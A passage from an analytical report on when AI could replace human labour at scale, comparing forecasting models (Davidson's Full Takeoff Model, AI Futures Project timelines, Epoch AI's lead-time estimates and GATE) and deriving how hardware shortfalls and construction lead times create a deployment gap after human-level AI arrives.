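C is the compute for experiments and L is coding labor, both adjusted for diminishing returns. α is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, with a median estimate of −0.155. Since ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so X cannot exceed α^(1/ρ)·C. If the compute for experiments is fixed, even an unlimited number of AI coders would speed up research only to a certain point. The forecasters are very unsure where that point is, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to about 200 times the normal rate of progress.

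L grows with roughly the square root of the number of coders, so having a hundred times as many coders helps about as much as making the coders ten times faster. This supports the claim that a modest number of copies is enough, because a company gains little from running millions more. It also means that those copies may have less effect than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell that raises a related problem. Even with millions of automated researchers, how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results may limit progress.

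Better research taste could compensate for the shortage by making each experiment more informative. With Lifland's median parameters, however, improvements in taste alone would not make progress accelerate. Once research is fully automated, each doubling of its speed would take 20% longer than the previous one. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the others, the company relies more on additional compute, and in some of them progress stalls until more compute is available. The time it takes to build chips and data centers therefore matters for AI research as well as for the labor market, and a forecast of what happens after the arrival date needs to include it.

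### Reading the dates as predictions about jobs

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), an article on a website about AI tools, mistakenly called this a change in the "AI replaces coders" timeline. The mistake is easy to make because the forecasters describe the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point without laying anyone off, and the milestone does not cover programmers who work at banks or hospitals.

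The forecasters have tried to prevent some misreadings. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were later. The 2026 update from the AI Futures Project states that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it. The definition of Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI allows for a world with too few chips to automate all remote work at once, so an employment forecast would need further assumptions about hardware and employers.

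Their use of revenue as evidence fits less well with this reply. The December 2025 post from the AI Futures Project starts from about $20 billion a year in revenue at frontier AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and extrapolates to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gives some weight to the date when AI revenue makes up most of the world economy, which he considers a decent proxy for the arrival of AGI. But AI could earn that much only if it were already working throughout the economy, with enough chips to run it. Treating that date as the date of arrival therefore assumes that the deployment gap is close to zero.

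Expert surveys can be misread in a similar way. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the same post cites, gave a median of 2047 for when machines can, without help, do any task better than people, and 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. The 69-year difference cannot be used as an estimate of the deployment gap, the time needed to build hardware and reorganize workplaces, because both descriptions are about what machines could do and neither specifies how many have to be running. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The difference shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

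## The view that there will be ample hardware to run AI when it arrives

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) includes the supply of chips. It simulates the world economy and tracks the compute available for training AI, running it and doing research. Davidson wanted to know how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate all of them. Automating a task here requires enough chips to replace the people doing it, so a shortage of runtime compute could delay full automation by years, though according to a footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's website, the difference is mostly less than one year.

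### From a training run to the whole economy

At each short time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the money spent on compute, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of 2020. The result determines which tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^32 FLOP to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can perform all of them. This gap is four orders of magnitude, but Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. Modestly larger brains seem to be much more capable, which is evidence for a small gap. However, language models seem to need about 10,000 times as much training compute for some tests as for others, which is evidence for a larger one.

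The simulation then checks whether there is enough compute to run the AI. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI worker needs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 20% level and 10^17 FLOP/s for the hardest tasks. The summary uses 10^16 FLOP/s for human-level AI. These figures assume 2020 algorithms, so better software lowers them. If AI can perform a task and there is enough compute to replace the people doing it, AI takes over and those people immediately move to the remaining tasks.

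Training competes for compute with three other activities: producing goods and services, research on chips, and research on software. A simple version of the formula for goods and services is

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − a)) × E^(0.5a)

Y is the yearly output of the world economy, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labor, E is the effective compute that runs AI in production, and a is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. Capital's exponent stays at 0.5 whatever the value of a, so even when a is 1 and AI has taken over the whole role of labor, doubling the number of AI workers without adding physical capital raises output by only about 40%.

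The full model uses a formula that makes it harder for plentiful inputs to make up for scarce ones. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no extra capital would make the world economy about six times as large and chip research about a hundred times as fast.

Research and economic growth determine the compute available at the next step. Davidson estimates from past data that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times each time cumulative spending on chip research doubles. For software, efficiency doubles only 1.25 times with each doubling of cumulative spending. A larger economy also has more money for chips. The next training run is therefore larger, AI can do more tasks, and research speeds up again.

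Investment accelerates once investors and governments recognize what AI is worth. Davidson calls this the "wake up" and places it when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which people are paid about $3 trillion a year to do. (Another footnote in Open Philanthropy's version gives 3%.) From then on, the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches about 10%, spending on chips doubles about every three years, and research budgets grow faster than before.

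With Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work along the way, and about 5 years if it does some. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the software Epoch AI wrote for the project. In 10,000 runs of the model with randomly drawn inputs, the median time is 2.9 years, with one run in ten taking less than 0.8 years and one in ten more than 12.5. The median is shorter than 5 years partly because many draws put the two levels closer together, and partly because some make AI research easier to automate than other work.

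Davidson's median year for full automation is 2043, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it does not come before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, gives a slightly later median year of 2045 and a median of 3.6 years.

The date depends less on the threshold than it does in Bio Anchors, because a higher threshold gives weaker AI more time to speed up the research. In the best-guess runs, thresholds of 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP lead to full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050.

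### Why the simulated world rarely lacks runtime compute

The footnotes in Open Philanthropy's version describe runtime compute as "rarely a bottleneck". The main reason is that a world that can complete a training run of 10^36 FLOP within months has enough chips to run about ten trillion human-level AIs, or more than a thousand for every person alive. Even if this count were a thousand times too high, AI workers would still outnumber people.

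By that time, computing power is also growing extremely fast. These are the median doubling times in the simulations, in years:

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Davidson thinks the model's figure for the growth of world output is too high, because the model assumes employers adopt AI instantly. If the other two columns are roughly right, though, a shortage of AI workers that would last a decade at earlier rates could disappear within a year or two. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the simulated world can typically run 10 billion human-level AIs less than two years after training the first one.

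The research behind this acceleration needs relatively few AI workers. The simulation starts with 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in chip research, and Davidson thinks both numbers are 10 to 100 times too high. So a hardware shortage that kept AI from replacing the world's office workers might still let it replace these researchers.

The report works through a case with a threshold of 10^32 FLOP, far below the best guess. The training run takes four months, and afterwards 10% of its chips can run 100 million AI researchers at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Davidson assumes that doubling software efficiency would by then take 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times as many as when the report was written, and expects the first doubling to take about a month. The same chips could then run 200 million AI researchers. The calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments,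 which could slow this research considerably.

Whether software progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. It will if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. According to Open Philanthropy's version, Davidson puts the chance of this happening for a time at about 65%. Progress accelerated similarly in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, which also count compute for experiments.

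Developers can also bring the arrival date forward by using spare runtime compute in place of training compute. This shortens Davidson's best-guess forecast by about five years, but it uses up the surplus. In Davidson's example, the developer gives up 99% of the work that the same chips could do with the full model. If developers take this substitution as far as it will go, they reach full automation with just enough chips to run the AI. So, at least at first, they can't have both the five-year gain and an enormous surplus of AI workers. With a low threshold there is little surplus to begin with, so the gain in time should be smaller too.

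In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of a draft pointed out that the model had this trade switched off and urged Davidson to turn it on because the results were so sensitive to it. Davidson lists it among the reasons the published median is ten years earlier than that of Bio Anchors. It is unclear how far the trade can go. Davidson thought that experiments supported it over a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it almost without limit. The reviewer's theoretical analysis put the limit at about three orders of magnitude.

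### Thresholds closer to the training runs of 2026

All of this assumes a very high threshold. Davidson warns that there may be too few AIs to speed up research if the threshold is below 10^28 FLOP. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that a lack of runtime compute could delay the automation of chip research at thresholds below about 10^31 FLOP, though Davidson marked that number as unconfirmed.

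xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run on Epoch AI's public list in mid-2026, though undisclosed runs may well be larger. It used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a twentieth of Davidson's warning level (10^28) and one two-billionth of the best-guess threshold (10^36). But those thresholds assume 2020 algorithms, and xAI trained Grok 4 with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the run was equivalent to using 243 times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 12 times the warning level and about one eight-millionth of the best-guess threshold. If efficiency improved by 30% a year, as Davidson had expected, the run was equivalent to only 2 × 10^27 FLOP, still below the warning level.

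Since Grok 4 cannot do all cognitive work, the tripling rate would rule out a threshold below 10^28 FLOP. Thresholds of 10^30 or 10^31 would still be possible and could mean a large hardware shortage on the arrival date. The table below assumes a training run of 10^7 seconds and a need for a billion AI workers, each requiring 10^16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. It also assumes that the same share of the world's chips is available for running AI as was used for the training run. The last three columns give the years needed to close the shortage at different growth rates.

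| Threshold in FLOP | AI workers on arrival | Shortfall factor | Compute grows 1.6-fold a year | Compute grows 3.3-fold | Compute grows 3.3-fold, software triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 1 million | 1,000 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 10^30 | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 10^31 | 100 million | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^32 | 1 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^36 | 10 trillion | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

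The rate of 1.6-fold a year is roughly what Davidson expected from human investment alone after the "wake up", counting both the number and quality of chips. If hardware grew no faster than that and software did not improve, a threshold of 10^30 FLOP would mean a ten-year wait. The model's short delays for low thresholds therefore depend heavily on better software and on AI speeding up research.

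The world's AI computing power has actually grown about twice as fast, by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 by Emberson's estimate. If that continued and the compute needed per AI worker also fell by a factor of three each year, the wait would be two years without any further acceleration. Neither assumption is certain, because sales of computing power have grown more slowly than the stock, and the factor of three measures training efficiency, which may not carry over fully to running a model.

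Two other assumptions could change the shortfall by much more than a factor of three. With the 10^17 FLOP/s that the *Takeoff speeds report* uses for the hardest tasks, every shortfall in the table would be ten times larger. On the other hand, the largest run may use only a small part of the world's chips. If it uses 1% of them and half of all chips can run AI workers, every shortfall is fifty times smaller, and the threshold at which there are just enough chips drops from 10^32 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

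If the effective compute of the largest training runs keeps growing at its recent pace of 10.7-fold a year, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it would reach 2 × 10^30 FLOP in the second half of 2026 and 10^32 in 2028. On these assumptions, there should be enough chips to run a billion AI workers if human-level AI arrives at the end of the decade. There may not be enough if it arrives in 2027, especially if its developer cannot rent chips from other owners. These dates shift by about a year for every tenfold change in the compute an AI worker needs.

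Epoch AI's estimate from tokens gives some support to the figure of 10^16 FLOP/s. In the Full Takeoff Model, that figure refers to 2020 algorithms. Dividing it by 243 to account for algorithmic progress since then gives 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, only two to three times Epoch AI's estimate of less than 2 × 10^13. The agreement may be partly luck, since the tokens came from tasks that current models can already do.

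A lower threshold also makes the simulated transition faster. When Davidson reran the simulations with thresholds centered on 10^31 FLOP, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the time from 20% to 100% automation fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. One cause is that a developer can enlarge its training run by using more of the existing chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one company buys most of the yearly output of Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC and makes the largest training run a hundred times bigger. This could make AI arrive much sooner without adding to the world's stock of chips, so the faster transition could begin with a larger shortfall.

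Even a threshold of 10^36 FLOP does not guarantee a surplus of hardware. Davidson assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by the same factor for small and large training runs. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected that the factor can grow with the size of the run, citing a comparison of LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for language, with the transformers that replaced them. Extrapolating the difference from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the reviewer calculated that one such change in design would be worth about 150 times more than Davidson's method implies, and three would be worth several million times more.

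Human-level AI would then arrive after a far smaller training run, on far fewer chips. Suppose the three changes mean that training takes 3 million times less compute than the model predicts. If the compute needed to run each AI falls by the square root of that, as it roughly would if developers split the savings evenly between a smaller network and less data, the ten trillion AI workers become about six billion. If only training compute falls, they become about three million. Six billion would still be ample for the whole economy, but three million would be about 300 times too few.

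The reviewer also thought that a new training or prompting method might be enough to reach human-level AI within a few years. In that case, the number of AI workers when it arrived would depend on the chips already in service, and the enormous stock of chips in the high-threshold simulations would not exist yet.

### Delays in making chips and in using AI

Unlike a software improvement, a better chip design has to go into production before it can be used, and sometimes the manufacturer first has to install new equipment or build a new plant. The model includes a delay between chip research and production of the new chips, though the *Takeoff speeds report* describes this delay as optional. The model also distinguishes the chips made in a given year from the total stock, so faster production takes time to have much effect on the total.

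The simulation greatly simplifies the rest of the supply chain. It calculates computing power as money multiplied by FLOP per dollar, and does not model electricity, memory or data-center buildings separately. The only way to represent a shortage of transformers for the power grid, for example, would be to lower the general growth rate of chip spending. Davidson also leaves out the rise in chip prices when demand jumps.

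AI workers in the model concentrate on software and chip design. They speed up the construction of chip plants only indirectly, by making the whole economy grow faster. Davidson considers this a cautious assumption, since demand for chips would be a strong reason to use AI to produce them. In the simple version of the formulas, AI becomes more important than growing human investment for software and chip design once it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, and for the quantity of chips once it has automated about 45%.

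Davidson also assumes how investment grows rather than modeling how companies decide what to spend, and he calls his treatment of investment before and after the "wake up" hacky. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the later economic model GATE and thought it did a better job than earlier models, including Davidson's, of representing how companies earn money from automation and invest it in new chip plants.

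Davidson's model includes no delay between developing an AI and using it, not even the year that his definition of "readily" allows for changing procedures. He partly accounts for the difficulty of reorganizing work by placing the 20% and 100% levels closer together. His reasoning is that if work must be heavily reorganized before an AI is useful, the AI will not automate much until it can do nearly the whole job.

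The reviewer doubted that this was an adequate substitute for a delay. Progress can only become extremely fast if each improvement takes effect almost immediately and helps to produce the next. A fixed minimum delay limits how fast this cycle can run, however close together the two levels are. The AI Futures Project later added such a delay to its own model to account for the time it takes to train a new AI. The time needed to manufacture a chip limits the speed of hardware progress in the same way.

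To allow for these frictions, Davidson lengthens the transition from 20% to 100% by about 30%. This alone would raise the median from 2.9 to 3.8 years, but Davidson's final median is 3 years because the adjusted forecast also gives more weight to a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The frictions are more visible at the slow end of the forecast, where Davidson now gives a 10% chance that the transition takes more than 20 years, rather than more than 12.5 years.

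The 30% covers delays in using AI for AI research, in moving people to new work and in gathering training data. It does not cover the time that hospitals, banks or government offices would take to adopt AI, because the start and end of the transition are still defined by what AI could readily automate. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

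## The view that construction lead times delay labor substitution by years

Davidson's simulation calculates computing power by multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar, so a larger budget brings more chips without a longer wait. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that the wait gets longer as the budget grows. A company can rent a thousand chips within days, but one that wants tens of millions may have to wait for someone to build power plants and chip factories.

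The Epoch AI post is about how fast AI companies can expand and does not discuss jobs. But the hardware for running AI workers has the same lead times, so forecasters can use the post's figures to estimate a deployment gap.

### How lead times grow with scale

The post lists what holds a company up at each level of investment, and for how long:

| What the company needs | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
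|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The middle column is not the price of each item. A chip plant costs far less than $300 billion, but a company investing that much in compute would want more chips than upgraded plants could supply. TSMC made the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

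Some of the estimates rest on particular cases. Google Cloud asks customers to reserve chips between six hours and three days ahead. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. Upgrading a chip plant takes about two years because the machines, most of them from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive and then need to be installed and tuned. Building a new plant takes about three years, judging by TSMC's site in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add more.

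Other construction times are far from the estimates. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five years from plan to completion. Epoch AI chose figures near the low end for very large sites because their owners build them in phases and can work on several buildings at once. The estimates date from September 2025, and lead times measured in 2026 may replace some of them.

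Second and Ho derive a rule from the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the six rows, with spending on a logarithmic scale, does rise by 1.0 year per tenfold increase. Near the end of the post, however, they write that lead times might grow by "only" 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which suggests that their estimate was 8 months, not a year. They do not explain the difference. A thousandfold expansion would add three years to the lead time at a year per tenfold increase, two years at 8 months and one year at 4 months.

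They apply the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute in 2025. That compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect the trillion-dollar cluster around 2035.

It isn't clear how the rule produces a delay of five years. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion dollars is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, which would add 1.8 years if each step adds one. If the first tenfold step takes a year longer than at the old pace, and the second takes two years longer, the delay is 2.6 years. Epoch AI describes the adjustment only in words, as delays that accumulate. Five years is close to the whole lead time of a trillion-dollar project, which is 4.5 years under the rule if the lead time is zero at $30 million. But OpenAI's growth up to 2025 already reflected the lead times of the hardware it was using then,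 so only the additional lead time should count.

A longer lead time also doesn't necessarily slow growth. A company certain in 2025 that it would want a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 could have ordered it in 2025. In this argument, growth slows because investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, and a longer lead time makes them wait longer to find out.

Second and Ho acknowledge that builders could shorten lead times by starting on permits before they have the money, by spending more, or eventually by using robots. They still expect a slowdown, which they say could be worse than predicted if, for example, there are too few trained construction workers.

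### Compute growth since the forecast

So far, the largest AI companies have increased their compute spending faster than even the forecast without longer lead times. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in November 2026 OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). In mid-2025, OpenAI was spending $13 billion a year. By mid-2026, that would have risen to about $29 billion at the 2.2-fold annual growth of the forecast without longer lead times, or to about $20 billion at the average growth of about 1.5-fold a year on the delayed path to a trillion dollars in 2035.

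The largest construction projects have kept up. According to Epoch AI, the record computing power of a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It rose from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025.

This is weak evidence against the forecast. With lead times of one to three years, many data centers that opened in 2026 must have been under way before the post appeared, and the longest lead times apply at a scale that no company has reached. AI companies can also grow for a while without new construction by renting a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, a 20% share will double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within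 five. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's stock. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027.

The world's output of computing power is a better measure, and its growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about 6-fold in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Lead times need not be the cause, because demand surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. Signs of further slowing since then are not statistically significant, and they may also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

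OpenAI's own plans include a slowdown. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), a company presentation from July 2026 put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though that target may have used a narrower definition of spending. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and reaches the $856 billion total at a constant growth rate, its spending will grow 1.65-fold a year, to about $370 billion in 2030.

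That growth rate is close to the delayed path's 1.5-fold, but the plan starts from a much higher level. In 2025, OpenAI's estimated stock of compute ($15 billion) was slightly higher than its annual spending ($13 billion). At the same ratio, spending $370 billion a year in 2030 corresponds to a stock of about $420 billion, which would reach a trillion dollars early in 2032. The ratio could well be higher, because OpenAI rents most of its hardware and a year's rent is normally less than the purchase price. If hardware costs three times its annual rent, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Under the plan, OpenAI would therefore reach a trillion dollars between 2030 and 2032 rather than in 2035, if it can raise the money and its suppliers deliver.

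### From lead times to a deployment gap

In the earlier claims assessor example, hardware that doubled every year closed an eightfold shortfall in three years. The formula below extends that example to the case where the AI's arrival leads buyers to order much more hardware. The formula is this report's own derivation, not part of Epoch AI's argument.

Let F be the shortfall factor on the arrival date. At first, capacity grows g0-fold a year, because suppliers are still delivering what buyers ordered before the AI arrived. On the arrival date, buyers place much larger orders. This new hardware starts work L years later, and from then on capacity grows g1-fold a year. After t years, capacity has grown by a factor of g0^t if t is no more than L, and by g0^L × g1^(t − L) if t is more than L. The gap ends when this factor reaches F. Solving for t gives

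gap = ln F / ln g0, if this is at most L

gap = L + (ln F − L ln g0) / ln g1, otherwise

If F is 1 or less, there is enough hardware on the arrival date and no gap from this cause.

If the shortfall factor is 1,000, g0 is 3.4, L is three years and g1 is 10, the gap is 4.4 years. The value for g0 is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth factor for the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size. Three years is between the lead times for upgrading a chip plant and building a new one. In those three years, capacity grows by a factor of 3.4^3, or about 39. It still has to grow 25-fold, which takes another 1.4 years at the faster rate.

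The gap would be 3.0 years if the new hardware could start work immediately, and 5.6 years if growth never sped up. The table gives the gap for other shortfalls and for a lead time of five years.

| Shortfall factor | No lead time | Lead time of 3 years | Lead time of 5 years | Growth never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
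| 10,000 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

A three-year lead time lengthens the gap by only 1.4 years when the shortfall is 1,000, because earlier orders keep arriving. It would lengthen the gap by the full three years only if capacity stopped growing until the new hardware arrived. When the shortfall is less than 39, earlier orders make it up before the new hardware arrives.

g1 is the least certain value. Even the hardware added each quarter grew only about 6-fold during the surge of 2023, so tenfold yearly growth of the whole stock would be extraordinary. If g1 is 5, the gap in the main example is 5.0 years. Changing g0 makes less difference as long as growth speeds up later. The gap is 4.8 years if g0 is 2.5, the recent growth rate of You's quarterly additions. It is 4.0 years if g0 is 4.6, Li's growth rate for the capacity to run agents. If growth never speeds up, these two values of g0 give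 gaps of 7.5 and 4.5 years.

New hardware would arrive in stages, with upgraded chip plants delivering before new ones. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for two years, then 5-fold a year until new plants open after four and a half years, and 10-fold a year after that, the gap is 4.7 years. The single step in the formula is therefore a reasonable simplification here.

Better software could matter more than any of these changes. If the compute needed per AI worker falls by a factor of three every year, g0 is 10.2 instead of 3.4, and even a shortfall of 1,000 disappears just before the first new orders arrive. The view that lead times delay substitution by years therefore depends on a large shortfall and slow software progress after the arrival date.

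### Why a fixed lag gives the wrong dates

The shortfall factor is smaller for an AI that arrives later, so the construction delay is not 4.4 years for every arrival date.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% probability to arrival at the start of 2028, 50% to 2032 and 25% to 2040. The shortfall factor would be 1,000 at the start of 2028. The example assumes that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the number of AI workers needed stays the same, and employers are ready to use them immediately. The table shows when large-scale substitution happens, in decimal years (2033.6 is August 2033).

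| Arrival | Probability | Shortfall factor on arrival | Substitution if hardware growth does not respond | Substitution if growth rises to 10-fold after 3 years | Arrival plus 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028.0 | 25% | 1,000 | 2033.6 | 2032.4 | 2030.2 |
| 2032.0 | 50% | 7.5 | 2033.6 | 2033.6 | 2034.2 |
| 2040.0 | 25% | 0.0004 | 2040.0 | 2040.0 | 2042.2 |

If hardware growth does not respond to the AI's arrival, perhaps because suppliers are already building as fast as they can, the capacity date is August 2033 in every case. Substitution needs both the AI and the hardware, so it happens on the later of the two dates:

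substitution date = the later of the arrival date and the capacity date

If AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2032, it would not replace workers on a large scale any sooner, because the wait for hardware would be 5.6 years instead of 1.6. After the capacity date, a delay in AI's arrival, such as from 2038 to 2040, would delay substitution by the full two years, and faster construction would make no difference.

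The last column adds 2.2 years to each date, which is the average gap when hardware does not respond. The average substitution date is therefore right, in early 2035, but the individual dates are wrong. The fixed lag gives a 25% chance of large-scale substitution in early 2030, when there would be hardware for only about one in 70 of the AI workers needed. If the AI arrives in 2040, the fixed lag adds a wait of more than two years for chips that have been in service since 2033.

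If new orders speed up hardware growth, human-level AI arriving in 2028 instead of 2032 brings labor substitution forward by 1.2 years, less than a third of the four-year difference in arrival dates. The new orders make no difference for the 2032 arrival, because existing orders cover the hardware shortfall before the new ones are delivered.

The arrival dates in this example span twelve years, but without a response the substitution dates span only about six, and 75% of the probability falls on a single date. If a forecaster already thought hardware would be the obstacle, news that brings the expected arrival forward can therefore leave their forecast of job losses almost unchanged.

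The capacity date is also uncertain and depends heavily on the growth rate. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. On Second and Ho's delayed path, spending grows 1.5-fold a year, so computing power would roughly double annually. If the world's capacity only doubled each year from 2028, the capacity date would move from August 2033 to the end of 2037. The gap would be ten years for the 2028 arrival and six for the 2032 arrival, while there would still be enough hardware for the 2040 arrival. A full forecast would pair each arrival date with a range of capacity dates and use the later date in each pair.

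### When slower construction also delays arrival

The two-date rule takes the arrival date as given, but slow construction can also delay that date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on METR's time horizon for coding tasks.

In their model, the time horizon depends on the effective compute used for training, and companies find better algorithms only by spending compute on experiments. Both the time horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. Given these assumptions, the two growth rates have to stay in proportion:

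future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the yearly increase in the logarithm of a quantity. If compute growth falls by half, a time horizon that used to double every 7 months will double every 14 months.

The equation holds only if the time horizon rises in a straight line with training compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with the same algorithms. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. After they gave each combination of family and test its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The lines flatten slightly at the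 top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate in 2033 on tasks that take a person one month, instead of in 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

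The model leaves out a possibility that the first view relies on, which is that AI researchers could improve software quickly without more chips. If they can, slow construction would delay the arrival date much less. OpenAI has also changed its spending plans since 2025.

If the model is right, though, slow construction both delays the AI's arrival and lengthens the gap that follows. The AI arrives when compute reaches a certain level, whatever the year. If the developer's share of the world's chips and the compute per AI worker at that level are the same, the shortfall factor on arrival is also the same, and slower growth takes longer to close it. Suppose halving the growth rate moves the arrival from 2028 to 2032. On the original hardware path, the shortfall factor would have dropped from 1,000 in 2028 to 7.5 by 2032, leaving a gap of 1.6 years. On the slower path, where capacity grows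 only 1.84-fold a year, the factor is still 1,000 in 2032, and closing the gap takes another 11 years unless growth speeds up again.

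## The view that investors build ahead and pay for speed

The gap formula assumes that buyers order more hardware only once the AI exists. Investors who see it coming could order earlier. In the main example, with a shortfall factor of 1,000 and a lead time of three years, the gap is 4.4 years if buyers order on the arrival date, 3.0 years if they order three years before it, and 1.6 years if they order six years before it. Investors could also pay suppliers to work faster, which would shorten the three-year lead time.

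*GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) expresses both ideas in equations. Epoch AI published it in March 2025 to simulate how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another.

### A planner with foresight

The simulation starts in 2025 and moves forward a year at a time. An imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs the whole economy. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI hardware, research on better chips, research on better software, and other capital such as factories and machines. The planner also splits the available compute between training AI and running it. The planner tries to give an average household as much well-being from consumption as possible over the long run, treating a benefit as worth 5% less for each year it is delayed.

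By default, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows from the first year how much compute it will take to automate each task and that AI will eventually be able to do all of them. A computer searches for the best plan by starting from a guess at 160 years of decisions and adjusting that guess until it stops finding improvements.

No such planner exists, but a market might make similar choices. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, points out that the two would match if people could trade claims on every future outcome and the benefits of research went to whoever paid for it. Where those conditions don't hold, the model shows what building ahead would be worth to the world as a whole, and real investors may build less.

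### How many digital workers each task gets

*GATE* places every economically useful task on a scale from 0, the easiest, to 1, the hardest. Physical tasks are on the scale too, although the model has no robots. For a task at position i, the number of digital workers is

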